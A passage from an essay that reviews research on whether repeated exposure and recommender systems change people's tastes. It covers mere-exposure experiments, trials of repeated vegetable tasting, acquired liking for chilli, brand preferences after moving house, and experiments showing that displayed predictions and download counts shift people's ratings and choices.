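Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, tried to get closer to ordinary listening. They chose 40 unfamiliar instrumental passages in the style of popular music and sorted them into four levels of complexity, using ratings from eight professional musicians. Participants heard each passage 28 times over about four weeks. Liking rose steadily at every level, although the researchers had expected that people might tire of simple music and come to like complex music more.

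The most likely reason for the difference is spacing. Most people would tire of hearing the same 15 seconds 32 times in under an hour, but 32 times over a month is roughly how often they might hear a song on the radio. Madison and Schiölde note that the declines in liking in earlier studies came mainly from synthetic sounds, single-line melodies or repetition within one session. Attention also matters, since the students who were busy with the story heard just as many repetitions in one sitting and did not tire of them.

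Their experiment also has a weakness, because every passage was played 28 times and the comparison is therefore between early and late ratings, not between much-heard and little-heard music. If participants gradually became more generous with the scale, that would look like growing enjoyment. But the result is also hard to explain by relative frequency alone, since ratings rose at all four levels even though no passage was played more often than the others. The results for the orchestral excerpts are hard to explain this way too. The excerpts that students heard 32 times should have stood out most, yet the close listeners liked them less than the ones they heard 8 times.

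Some older experiments lasted even longer. Zajonc describes a 1924 study by Moore and Gilliland, who played jazz and classical records to their students once a week for 25 weeks. The students came to like the classical records more, but their liking for the jazz did not change. Zajonc warned that in many of these early studies the experimenter was also the teacher, often announced his own preferences beforehand, and let students answer aloud in front of each other.

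### Things people already like or dislike

Most of the items in these experiments started out close to neutral. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) tested how repeated exposure affects people's responses to things they already like or dislike. Forty people came to six sessions at least a day apart. At each session they sniffed seven pens and rated them on a scale from 0 to 600. Six of the pens smelled of cheese, faeces, leather, lilac, shampoo or strawberry, and the seventh had no smell.

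All the smells became more familiar, but only lilac, shampoo and the empty pen became significantly more pleasant. Leather's pleasantness rating rose slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance. Ratings for the two foul smells and for strawberry, the most pleasant of the set, did not change significantly.

Strawberry's rating might not have risen because it was already near the top of the scale. Delplanque and colleagues think otherwise, because its average rating left about 95 points of room. But the empty pen gained 111 points, which strawberry could not have matched, and many individuals must have had less than 95 points of room. The result for foul smells is more reliable, since their ratings had plenty of room to rise. Oddly, the empty pen gained the most even though it had no smell. People also rated it as smelling stronger by the end, so some of the change may have come from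 how they used the scale.

Repeated exposure has had mixed effects on how people feel about unpleasant things. Delplanque and colleagues cite experiments in which people came to dislike caged snakes and angry faces less, and another in which unpleasant words became more unpleasant.

### Does repetition reveal quality?

In 2003, the psychologist James Cutting tested whether people consider some paintings great partly because they see them so often. He briefly showed psychology students famous and obscure Impressionist paintings, with the obscure ones appearing four times as often. Afterwards, these students preferred the obscure paintings more often than students who had not seen the series did. Cutting concluded that mere exposure explains a good deal about how artistic canons form.

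However, all of his paintings were good. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) repeated the basic design with landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected 19th-century English painter, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". More than 100 students at the University of Leeds took part. During classes, one group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times, while a control group saw none. Both groups then rated all the paintings. Exposure made students like Kinkade's paintings less.

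Accounts of the Millais result differ. Matthew Kieran, one of the four researchers, said in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* that exposure made students like Millais more. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues say only that the drop they saw for Kinkade "was not the case" for Millais. The fall for Kinkade is therefore the more reliable result, and a rise for Millais is doubtful.

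Meskin and colleagues infer that repeated viewing helps people see how good a painting is. They propose a rough test of quality, in which people come to like bad art less with repetition and other art more. The experiment does show that exposure can lower liking after only a handful of showings, which a simple version of Cutting's theory doesn't predict. But it is weak evidence that quality is the cause, because it used only one painter on each side. Any difference between Kinkade and Millais might be responsible, such as colour, sentimentality or how much there is to look at. Simple pictures may become boring sooner. Or repetition may make judgments more extreme, as Mrkva and Van Boven argue, in which case students who disliked Kinkade's paintings from the start would have come to dislike them more.

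Other experiments fit the proposed test badly. The artworks in the 1972 experiment lost ground after five exposures, and few people would conclude that they had been bad all along. Zajonc's characters gained from repetition, although he had it on good authority that they fell far short of the minimum standards of Chinese calligraphy. (His students may not have been able to tell, of course.)

The researchers' choice of paintings also shows how selection could bias the test. For a follow-up, they considered using work by Armen Eloyan as examples of bad art, but dropped the paintings after coming to like them more, reasoning that bad paintings should have had the opposite effect. That is consistent with their theory, but excluding every bad painting that people come to like more would guarantee the finding that exposure doesn't make people like bad paintings more.

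There is better evidence that thinking about a work can change how much people like it. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, Belke, Leder and Carbon (2015) found that people came to prefer challenging portraits to ones that were easy to take in after evaluating both kinds repeatedly, but not after merely seeing them repeatedly. Belke and colleagues suggest that viewers were working out what the portraits meant. People have little chance to do that when they see a slide briefly during a lecture.

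### What to expect of a feed

A music service resembles these experiments fairly closely, because it plays the same tracks repeatedly and people often listen while doing something else. Suppose it plays the jazz listener an unfamiliar track that she feels neutral about, once a day for a month. She will probably come to like it somewhat more. If her liking follows Zajonc's logarithmic curve, most of the increase will come in the first week. There is much less reason to expect repetition to change how she feels about a track she already loves or can't stand.

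To give a listener a taste for jazz, exposure to some jazz tracks would have to make her like others she hasn't heard. Szpunar and colleagues describe experiments in which the effect did spread to new items, but those experiments used images flashed too briefly for people to notice. Madison and Schiölde found that the best predictor of liking a passage was having listened to similar music before. This could be because exposure created the taste or because people listened to styles they already liked.

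Social media feeds are less like the laboratory experiments, since they seldom show anyone the same post many times. They do repeat faces, voices, songs and formats, and it would not be surprising if people came to like those slightly more. If Mrkva and Van Boven are right, a creator's share of the feed matters more than the number of appearances. Seeing ten of a creator's videos a week would then increase a viewer's liking for that creator more in a feed of 50 videos than in a feed of 2,000.

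Clicks would be a poor measure of whether exposure makes people like something more. Zajonc reports work by Albert Harrison in which people most wanted to explore the words, characters and faces they liked least, with correlations between exploration and liking of −0.60 to −0.69. People look at new things because they are new, so a listener who has stopped clicking on an artist may have grown fonder of him but less curious.

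The experiments also lasted only minutes or weeks, and participants' answers had no consequences for them. They are evidence that repetition can make an unfamiliar, neutral thing a little more appealing, which is much less than Russell's claim requires. They also suggest that the mere-exposure law in Curmei and colleagues' simulations is too strong. The simulated users' preferences move towards whatever the system shows them, however much they dislike it at first, and they never tire of it. A system would gain little by repeatedly showing people like those in Delplanque's experiment something they found unpleasant.

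## Acquired tastes in food and consumer goods

An acquired taste, such as a liking for coffee or olives, is one that a person gains through repeated experience. This can take much longer than a laboratory experiment. Much of the best evidence concerns food, because researchers can serve people the same food for weeks and weigh what they leave uneaten.

### Trials with vegetables

In a typical trial, researchers choose a vegetable that children dislike or don't know and measure how much of it they eat. They serve it repeatedly over several weeks, measure again, and often return months later to see whether any change has lasted. *A Systematic Review of Methods for Increasing Vegetable Consumption in Early Childhood* (Holley, Farrow and Haycraft, 2017) found seven papers that tested repeated tasting on its own in children aged 2 to 5, using 7 to 14 tastings. Six of the seven found good evidence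 that it worked, in some cases six months later. According to *Developing Healthy Food Preferences in Preschool Children Through Taste Exposure*, children need eight to ten tastings on average, although some respond after five. Parents often give up sooner because they mistake a grimace for real dislike.

Karagiannaki, Ritz and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising Repeated Exposure*, ran a trial with daikon, a white radish, in kindergartens around Copenhagen. They expected children aged 3 to 6 to be unfamiliar with daikon and have no strong feelings about it. Three groups of children got 100 grams of grated daikon as an afternoon snack on seven occasions, either twice a week, once a week or every two weeks. The children sat together, ate as much as they liked and had to keep their opinions of it to themselves. A comparison group got no snacks.

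The researchers tested every group before the snacks, just after them, and three and six months later. At each test, the children tasted a piece of daikon and rated it on a scale of three smiley faces. On another day, they could eat up to 200 grams of it in slices. The trial began with 193 children, and the analysis covered 159, leaving out those who attended fewer than four of the snacks.

| Snacks | Liking at the start (1 to 3) | Liking at six months | Grams eaten at the start | Grams just after the snacks | Grams at six months |
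|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 2.0 | 2.5 | 30 | 61 | 110 |
| Once a week | 2.0 | 2.8 | 9 | 64 | 82 |
| Every two weeks | 1.9 | 2.7 | 15 | 75 | 90 |
| None | 2.0 | 2.7 | 13 | 35 | 85 |

Just after the snacks ended, the three snack groups were eating 31 to 60 grams more than at the start, while the comparison group was eating 22 grams more. By six months, every group was eating 70 to 80 grams more than at the start, and liking had risen about as much in the comparison group as in the snack groups.

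Karagiannaki and colleagues conclude that a few small tastings may be enough, because the comparison children had tasted daikon during the tests. By the last weighing, a child in that group could have tried it on seven earlier occasions. But the children were also older, bigger and more used to the researchers by then. As Karagiannaki and colleagues suggest, a trial would need another group, tested only at the start and at six months, to show how much the children would have eaten anyway.

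*To Taste or Not to Taste* (Johnson and Johnson, 2025) describes two other trials that give better evidence that the tastings had an effect. In a British trial, nursery children who got daikon as a weekly snack for ten weeks ate more of it afterwards and were still doing so at 36 weeks, while children who got no snacks showed smaller increases. In the other trial, a 12-week American programme of snacks, puppet shows and games got children to eat more jicama, a crisp root vegetable. Two years later, children who had not taken part were also eating more jicama, and both groups were eating more edamame, which the programme had not included. The programme children ate more jicama than the other children but not more edamame, so the programme seems to have increased how much jicama they ate beyond the effect of growing up.

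### Limits of repeated tasting

The Danish children who came to like daikon did not consistently come to like broccoli, cauliflower, celeriac or beetroot, even though broccoli and cauliflower belong to the same plant family as daikon. But they did eat more sliced daikon after eating snacks of grated daikon. Other trials have had mixed results on whether liking spreads to similar vegetables. If music works the same way, a listener who comes to like one jazz track might also like a live version of it, but not jazz in general.

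Tasting a food also seems to have less effect when children already dislike it. In one trial that Holley and colleagues describe, three-year-old twins tasted a disliked vegetable every day for two weeks and got stickers for doing so. Their intake of it rose by about 4 grams, compared with 0.6 grams for children who got neither the tastings nor the stickers. In a French trial, eight servings of a vegetable that toddlers felt neutral about raised their intake of it by about 64 grams, and the increase lasted six months. The trials differed in other ways, but the laboratory experiment with smells showed a similar pattern.

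Children may need added flavours to learn to like bitter vegetables. In a small American trial, seven plain tastings made children like cauliflower more, but not Brussels sprouts. Serving the sprouts with cream cheese did increase liking, even when children later got them plain. Holley and colleagues point out that the trial did not measure changes in consumption, so it may have missed an effect of plain tastings. Added flavours seem unnecessary for a milder vegetable. *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food* describes a trial with artichoke purée in which children's intake of the plain purée rose more after plain servings than after sweetened ones.

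Children can also eat more of a food without liking it more. Johnson and Johnson describe an eight-month trial that added nine fruits and vegetables to American preschool menus. Compared with children at another centre, those who got the new menus became more willing to try turnip, rutabaga and beet, but they did not like any of the vegetables significantly more. Perhaps they had learned that these foods were safe to eat, which is a change in belief. In the Danish trial, the twice-a-week group ate the most daikon by the end but rated it lowest, although the differences in ratings were small enough to be due to chance.

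Published studies probably make the method look better than it is. Appleton, Hemingway and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing vegetable intakes*, reviewed 140 attempts of all kinds to get people to eat more vegetables. Of these, 83% showed some improvement, but most effects seemed small and inconsistent. They thought failed attempts had probably gone unpublished, and found that few researchers had considered long-term effects.

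### How people come to like chilli

Chilli is a stronger case because eating it is painful at first. Capsaicin, the compound that makes it hot, activates the receptor that detects heat, and people are born averse to the burn. In *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, Rozin and Schiller (1980) used interviews, observations and taste tests in a Mexican village and the United States to study how that aversion turns into enjoyment.

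In Rozin and Schiller's study, the Mexican villagers ate chilli about three times a day and the Americans two or three times a week. *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake* (Siebert, Lee and Prescott, 2022) reports that 88% of the Mexican participants in that study liked chilli, as did 68% of the Americans. All the Mexican participants said that children start with small amounts, which families gradually increase. Rozin and Schiller concluded that such gradually increasing exposure seems to be enough to produce a liking for chilli.

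Rozin and Schiller found that people who liked chilli still felt the irritation and had come to enjoy the same sensation that puts others off. Later evidence is mixed. In one experiment that Siebert and colleagues describe, people who ate chilli rated the burn of capsaicin at 5.8 on average, while people who didn't rated it at 15.0, so chilli eaters may be enjoying a milder sensation. A later study by Rozin and others found that people do become less sensitive, but concluded that this was not the main cause of liking.

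Exposure can't be the whole explanation either, since Rozin and a colleague later reported that dogs and pigs in rural Mexico regularly ate leftovers containing chilli without coming to prefer it. Rozin and Schiller considered several reasons people might come to enjoy the burn. Chilli makes bland food tastier, it may have pleasant effects after a meal, and eating it can win approval. People may also enjoy the burn as they enjoy roller coasters, because their bodies react to a danger they know isn't real. On that account, the new liking depends partly on a change in belief.

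Most of this evidence comes from comparing people who already differed in many ways. Among the Americans, 46% of those who liked chilli said their parents had introduced them to it at home, compared with 6% of those who didn't. But parents who serve chilli also pass on their genes, and in a Finnish twin study, genetics accounted for an estimated 18% to 58% of the variation in liking for spicy food. In one small British experiment, twelve volunteers ate a spicy meal once a week for five weeks and found it more pleasant at the end than at the start, although their ratings went up and down in between. This suggests that liking for the burn can begin to grow within weeks, but it doesn't show how a lifelong liking develops.

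### What people buy after they move house

Trials can't easily follow people for decades, but researchers can use people's histories of moving house for a similar purpose. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2010) used these histories to study why Americans in different states buy different brands of everyday goods. Prices, advertising and shelf space differ between states, but so do people's past experiences, and it is hard to separate the effects of past and present conditions in people who have never moved. Someone who moves has the same shops as her new neighbours but a different past, so any lasting difference between her purchases and theirs may come from that past.

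The study covered 38,098 households and 238 product categories, such as canned soup and cola. Household members scanned the barcodes of what they bought between 2006 and 2008, and a survey asked where they had lived. For each category, the researchers calculated the leading brand's share of a household's purchases of the top two brands. They then placed each person who had moved on a scale:

relative share = (mover's share − birth state's share) / (new state's share − birth state's share).

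A score of 0 means she buys like people who never left her birth state, and a score of 1 means she buys like lifelong residents of her new state.

Recent movers scored about 0.6, meaning they had closed about 60% of the gap between buying habits in their birth state and their new state. Suppose people in a woman's birth state buy the leading brand 50% of the time and people in her new state buy it 70% of the time. Soon after moving, she buys it about 62% of the time. Her past has not changed, so Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute this jump to the new shops, prices and advertising. Closing half of the remaining 8-point gap takes about 25 years, which brings her to 66%. Movers still differed detectably from their neighbours after 50 years.

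The researchers tested whether people who move were different to begin with. Before moving, 115 people who moved near the end of the study had bought much the same brands as others in their birth states. If movers were simply a different sort of person, they should also differ from their neighbours on brands introduced after they moved, but they did not. Childhood experience wasn't decisive, because people who moved after the age of 25 also drifted towards the habits of their new state.

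It is less clear how far these preferences are tastes. Bronnenberg and colleagues use "brand preferences" to mean willingness to pay, which could reflect habit, beliefs about quality or the memory of old advertisements. They say their data can't fully separate these. They also cite older studies in which people often couldn't pick out their favourite brand in a blind tasting, so many of these preferences are probably not about flavour. The influence of the past was stronger for heavily advertised products and for those that people consume with others, such as beer. It was also substantial for other products, which suggests that habit plays some part.

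To describe the slow part of the change, the researchers imagined each shopper as having a stock of "brand capital", an average of her past purchases in which recent years count for more:

chance of buying the leading brand = 0.62 × current conditions + 0.38 × brand capital.

"The Evolution of Brand Preferences" estimates that a year's purchases lose half their influence on a shopper's preferences in about 26 years. Even so, a short campaign has little lasting effect. Suppose two brands split a market evenly, and one cuts its price enough to win 60% of shoppers who have no history with either. Its share rises at once to about 56%, and eventually to 60% if the price cut is permanent. If the brand restores its old price after a year, its share falls back to 50.1%.

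If tastes in music or video changed this slowly, an experiment lasting a few months would almost certainly miss the change, even if decades of similar recommendations would produce a large one. Some habits form faster. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite a finding by Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi that price cuts lasting only days or weeks had large effects on later purchases, but regard this as a separate phenomenon.

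### Did the taste change, or the skill?

Economists have another way to describe all these changes. In 1977 Stigler and Becker proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They argued that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in costs or incomes before concluding that tastes have changed.

Their main example was the observation that the more good music a person hears, the more of it she wants. In their model, people don't value hours of music for their own sake. They value "music appreciation", which they produce from time and skill:

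satisfaction = U(M, Z), where M = f(t, S).

Here M is music appreciation, Z is everything else she enjoys, t is the time she spends listening, and S is her musical skill, a form of what Stigler and Becker call consumption capital. Listening and education both build up S. The function U, which represents her tastes, never changes.

Suppose an hour of jazz gives a beginner one unit of appreciation, and two after a year of practice. If an hour of her time is worth $20, the cost of a unit falls from $20 to $10. She therefore consumes more appreciation, for the same reason that people buy more strawberries when they get cheaper. A far-sighted beginner will also listen more than her current enjoyment alone would justify, because each hour makes later hours more rewarding.

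The obvious objection is that this rules out taste change by definition, because whenever someone comes to like a thing, an economist can say that she has gained the skill of enjoying it. Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and even called it trivial in one sense. They defended it by arguing that it leads to better predictions, and that economists who attribute a change in behaviour to tastes tend to stop looking for an explanation.

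One such prediction is that the listener will spend more time on music only if her demand rises strongly when each unit takes less time. Suppose she began with three units a week, at an hour each, and a unit now takes half an hour. If she now wants eight units, she'll listen for four hours, but if she wants only five, she'll listen for two and a half. With harmful addictions such as heroin, use reduces the capital, so each unit of euphoria requires more of the drug. The user then takes more heroin only if his demand for euphoria falls little in response. Stigler and Becker therefore expected taxes to reduce beneficial addictions a great deal and harmful ones only a little.

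They also predicted that older people would adapt less to a new environment because they have fewer years in which to benefit from new skills. Bronnenberg and colleagues did find that people who moved later in life changed brands more slowly. But Bronnenberg and colleagues' model predicts the same pattern for shoppers who never think about the future. Older shoppers in the model adapt more slowly because they have more past purchases to outweigh.

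These predictions can test particular claims about how skill builds up, but they can't show that tastes are fixed. Substituting the formula for M into U makes satisfaction a function of hours of music, past listening and everything else. An economist who thought that listening had changed the woman's tastes could write down the same function and would predict the same choices. Coming to prefer jazz by learning how to listen to it is still a preference shift, so whether we call the change one of skill or taste matters less than it seems for the question of whether recommenders change people.

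### Time, repetition and choice

All these changes required repetition, over weeks for daikon, years for chilli in a Mexican childhood, and decades for brands. In nearly every case, people also consumed the product. Seeing a food may help change tastes, but the evidence is mixed. Johnson and Johnson describe two similar trials of picture books about vegetables. In Britain, children's liking rose more for the vegetable in their book than for another vegetable, while in Italy the two rose by similar amounts. A music service can provide the kind of experience that mattered in these studies because it plays people the music, whereas a shop's recommender can only show them a picture until they buy something.

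Few of the people in these studies set out to change their tastes. Adults chose the vegetables for the children, although the children could refuse to eat them. Chilli eaters enjoy the result, but many had encouragement. WNYC's *How Do We Grow To Like The Foods We Once Hated?* reports Rozin's view that liking chilli probably depends on how much other people have pressed or taught us to eat it. Enjoying a new taste doesn't settle whether the influence behind it was legitimate. Stigler and Becker assumed that their listener can foresee how practice will change her and choose it for that reason. The people who moved house chose a new state, but probably few of them noticed their shopping becoming more like their neighbours' over the next 25 years, and their receipts can't show whether they would have minded.

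## Laboratory experiments on recommendations and ratings

Many recommenders also show users how much they are predicted to like an item, as a star rating or a percentage match. Researchers have tested the effect of these predictions by showing people false ones. People's ratings move towards the false prediction, by up to about a third of the distortion. It is much less clear whether their enjoyment changes too.

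### Ratings follow the prediction

An early test used MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by computer scientists at the University of Minnesota. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, asked members to re-rate films they had already rated. Members mostly repeated their earlier rating when the site showed no prediction, but when it showed a "prediction" one star above or below that rating, they tended to shift in that direction. Some switched from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad*. In a second experiment, members rated films they had not rated before, and their ratings leaned towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate.

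The members who re-rated films did so from memory. Someone who can't recall whether she thought a film deserved three or four stars may choose four because the site shows four, without any change in how much she likes the film.

In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether the effect still appears when people rate something they have just experienced. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it immediately afterwards. The researchers randomly chose some people to be told that a recommender had predicted they would give it 1.5 stars out of 5, and others to be told 4.5. People who saw the low prediction before watching gave the episode 2.78 stars on average, and those who saw the high one before watching gave it 3.48. People who saw no prediction gave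 it 3.22. The team had reported the details two years earlier in the *Proceedings of the RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making*.

The second experiment used a real recommender and 197 new participants. Before watching a programme they hadn't seen, participants saw either the system's actual prediction of their rating, that prediction raised by 1.5 stars, that prediction lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. After subtracting the actual prediction from each rating, the average was 0.52 stars higher in the group shown raised predictions than in the group shown lowered ones. People who saw the actual prediction gave much the same ratings, on average, as people who saw none.

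In the third, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers shifted the predictions by varying amounts. When they raised the prediction by 1.5 stars, ratings averaged 0.53 stars above the true prediction, and when they lowered it by 1.5, ratings averaged 0.53 below. Smaller shifts had smaller effects, roughly in a straight line, so each star of distortion moved ratings by

(0.53 + 0.53) / 3 ≈ 0.35 stars.

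The same team's later review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), gives 0.35 as the general figure. The television experiments suggest a smaller one. Dividing the gaps between the high and low groups by the three-star difference in their predictions gives about 0.23 for the sitcom and 0.17 for the second experiment. The correlation between the distortion and a person's joke ratings also varied widely between people, averaging 0.37 but ranging from −0.27 to 0.87.

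### A changed experience or a changed answer

The sitcom experiment also tested whether predictions change people's enjoyment or only their ratings. Some participants saw the prediction before the episode and others only after it, just before they rated it. A prediction shown afterwards can't have changed how much people enjoyed the episode while watching, yet the gap between the high and low groups was still 0.55 stars, compared with 0.70 when the prediction came first. The researchers concluded that the effect probably occurs while people are deciding on a rating.

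This is good evidence that a prediction can change a rating without changing the experience, but it doesn't rule out that predictions sometimes change the experience too. Each group had only about 30 people, so the margin of error on the difference between the two gaps is about 0.65 stars either way. Seeing the prediction first could have made people enjoy the episode somewhat more or less.

The researchers also told some participants that the recommender was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. For them, the gap was only 0.25 stars, which could be due to chance. The researchers took this to mean that people treat a prediction partly as evidence and discount it when the source seems unreliable. That is plausible, but with groups of this size, the drop from 0.70 to 0.25 could also be due to chance.

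A rating costs nothing to give, so people may just be trying to be agreeable. The same team tested this with money in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018). Students saw a star rating beside each digital song and could buy the song at a price they named, up to 99 cents. Low (2018), a blog that carries the researchers' own summary, reports that the 169 students who took part believed the ratings were based on their past preferences. The researchers had actually assigned ratings at random or shifted real predictions up or down.

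Students offered more for songs with higher ratings. The increase was almost 20% per star according to the later review, and 10 to 15% according to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School. One more star would therefore add between 5 and 10 cents to a 50-cent offer. The effect persisted even when students had to listen to a song before naming a price.

A change in belief would explain the result well, whereas agreeableness is a poor explanation when people are spending their own money. Someone buying a song has to guess how much she will enjoy it over many future plays, and one hearing leaves her unsure. A rating she thinks is based on her own listening history looks like useful evidence. She could pay ten cents more because she expects to like the song later, even if she likes it no more now.

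Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, looked for signs of the effect in brain activity and pupil size, which they recorded with scalp electrodes and a camera. Thirty people had rated 64 songs about three months before the experiment. The researchers took each person's 15 highest-rated and 15 lowest-rated songs and cut two ten-second excerpts from each. Before each excerpt, participants received a message predicting that they would like or dislike the song, and afterwards they rated it from 1 to 9. The messages came from three supposed recommenders, which were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time.

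A "dislike" message lowered ratings of liked songs by 0.78 points, and a "like" message raised ratings of disliked songs by 0.55. Within the first ten songs, people gave the most accurate system higher trust ratings. When Cheung and colleagues compared ratings of the same songs under different systems, a "dislike" message from the 80% system produced ratings about a quarter of a point lower than one from the 20% system. Trust made no detectable difference to the effect of "like" messages.

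The finding about trust is fragile. A first analysis, which did not compare ratings song by song, found no sign that accuracy changed the effect of the messages. Also, under the 20% system, "dislike" usually came before a song the person liked, and the researchers' model of learning suggests that people picked this up. They may have marked songs down less because they took "dislike" as a sign that they would like the song.

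The recordings give only a rough check on whether enjoyment changed. Electrical activity in the alpha band, at 8 to 13 cycles a second, was slightly lower while people heard songs they liked than while they heard songs they disliked. If the messages had changed how people felt about the music, this activity might have shifted too, and the researchers detected no such shift. But the difference between liked and disliked songs was itself barely detectable in the 28 people analysed, and the researchers think alpha activity reflects attention more than reward. Pupil size seems to have tracked surprise. After a "dislike" message from the 80% system, pupils were wider for liked songs than for disliked ones, and under the 20% system it was the other way round. (The caption to one of the paper's charts gives the opposite directions.)

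All these experiments measured people's judgments soon after they saw a prediction. Adomavicius and colleagues say in their review that little research has looked at whether the bias lasts even a day. Researchers could test this by asking people to choose later, with no prediction on the screen. A week after the sitcom, for example, they could offer each viewer a choice between another episode of it and an episode of a programme with the same true prediction. If the 4.5-star group chose the sitcom more often than the 1.5-star group, the prediction would have affected more than the original rating. Some viewers might only remember that a recommender had rated it highly, so the researchers would also need to ask what they remembered. For the songs that students bought, plays over the following month would be more informative than the price. Cheung and colleagues could replay their excerpts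 without any messages and see whether the ratings went back to where they started.

### Download counts in parallel worlds

Sites also show people what others have chosen. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested the effect of this information in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to any song, rate it and download it.

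Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds". Each world kept its own counts, starting from zero, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times independently. They did this twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order, and then in a list with the most downloaded song at the top.

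The table gives the results as Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) report them in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*. Inequality is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs get the same number of downloads and close to 1 when one song gets them all. The last column is the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. For participants who saw no download counts, it is the average difference between random halves of the group.

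| Layout | Counts shown? | Inequality | Difference in a song's share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random order | No | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Grid, random order | Yes | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| List, sorted by downloads | No (random order) | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| List, sorted by downloads | Yes | 0.51 | 1.3 |

With 48 songs, the average share is about 2.1%, so a typical difference of 1.3 points is large. Which songs became hits depended partly on who happened to arrive first and what they downloaded.

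Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by how well it did among people who saw no download counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data to find out where the influence occurred. They split each download into two steps, choosing a song to listen to and then deciding whether to keep it. In their model, the first step depends on the song's position on the page, the appeal of its title and its download count:

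chance of listening ∝ position × (α × appeal + downloads).

α is the number of downloads at which the counts matter as much as the titles. The best-fitting value was about 900 for the grid and 200 for the list. Since each world ended with roughly 1,000 downloads, counts mattered more than titles for most of the list experiment but only matched them near the end of the grid experiment. The second step depends only on the song's quality.

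If this is right, the counts made people more likely to try popular songs but didn't change how much they liked them. Once people had heard a song, they were no more likely to download it because others had. The model reproduced the inequality in the list experiment almost exactly, at 0.52 against the real 0.51, and came fairly close for the grid. But its success is indirect evidence. Krumme and colleagues support the separation of the two steps partly with data from participants who saw no counts, which can't show how counts affect a decision to download. A more direct test would compare how often listeners downloaded the same song in worlds where it was popular and worlds where it was unpopular.

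A later experiment supports the same conclusion. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), by Salganik and Watts, reports that false information about popularity weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success and reduced the total number of downloads. If a high download count made people like a song, false counts should mainly have moved downloads from some songs to others. The drop in total downloads suggests that many people tried the falsely popular songs and didn't want them, although some may have lost interest in the site for other reasons.

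*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and others on a live website similar to Reddit. It covered more than 100,000 comments, some of which the researchers randomly gave a first upvote or downvote. Comments that started with an upvote got more upvotes from later readers. Comments that started with a downvote got more downvotes, but also enough extra upvotes to cancel them out. Readers were apparently willing to correct scores they thought were unfairly low.

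Music Lab participants could take part only once, so the experiment can't show whether the hits in a person's world became their favourites. Researchers could have played the songs again weeks later, without download counts, to people from different worlds. If people preferred the hits from their own world, that would suggest a lasting effect, but it might come from hearing those songs more often (mere exposure) rather than from seeing the counts.

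### What distorted ratings do to later recommendations

Even if a false prediction changes only the number a person reports, that number goes into the data on which the recommender trains. Suppose the pull found for jokes applies to a system's own mistakes:

reported rating = liking + 0.35 × (displayed prediction − liking).

For example, a viewer who would give a film 2.5 stars without seeing a prediction might report about 3 after the system predicts 4. The prediction then appears to be off by one star instead of one and a half, so the company overestimates the system's accuracy. Another viewer who would give the film 3.5 stars might also report about 3 after seeing a prediction of 2. The two viewers now appear to have the same taste, so a system that matches people who give similar ratings will start to recommend one viewer's favourites to the other.

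Adomavicius and colleagues leave open whether such errors build up or correct themselves. Under this formula, they should shrink if the system uses each reported rating as its next prediction for similar films. The first viewer's next prediction would be about 3, she would report about 2.7, and her following report would be closer still to 2.5. Without the pull, one rating would have corrected the error. Cosley and colleagues' experiments likewise suggested that recommenders would take longer than expected to recover from fake ratings.

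Deliberate distortion is different, because a company can repeat it. Suppose the company always displays one star more than its own estimate. If d is the error in that estimate, it settles where

d = 0.35 × (d + 1), which gives d ≈ 0.54.

The company's records will permanently overstate her liking by about half a star, although her taste has not changed. This has a drawback, since the MovieLens members noticed inaccurate predictions and were less satisfied with the system. The formula also holds only if the pull stays the same however often she sees inflated predictions, which none of these experiments tested.

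A company could try to undo the pull by calculation. Rearranging the formula gives

liking = (reported rating − 0.35 × displayed prediction) / 0.65,

which turns the first viewer's 3 back into about 2.5. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* proposes an algorithm that makes corrections after the fact. The difficulty is that the pull varies so much between people. Applying the average correction to someone who ignores predictions would introduce an error where there was none.

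Changing how predicted ratings are displayed is a more promising way to reduce the bias. Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven displays and found that graphics caused less bias than numbers, but none removed it. Recommendation lists without ratings produced no detectable bias in how people rated the items afterwards. Most social media feeds and music queues are closer to these lists, since they recommend items without showing a predicted rating. Anchoring is therefore a bigger problem for studies that use star ratings than for studies that count how often people play items, although the like and view counts on many feeds may still affect what people choose to open.

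## Field experiments with films, podcasts and music

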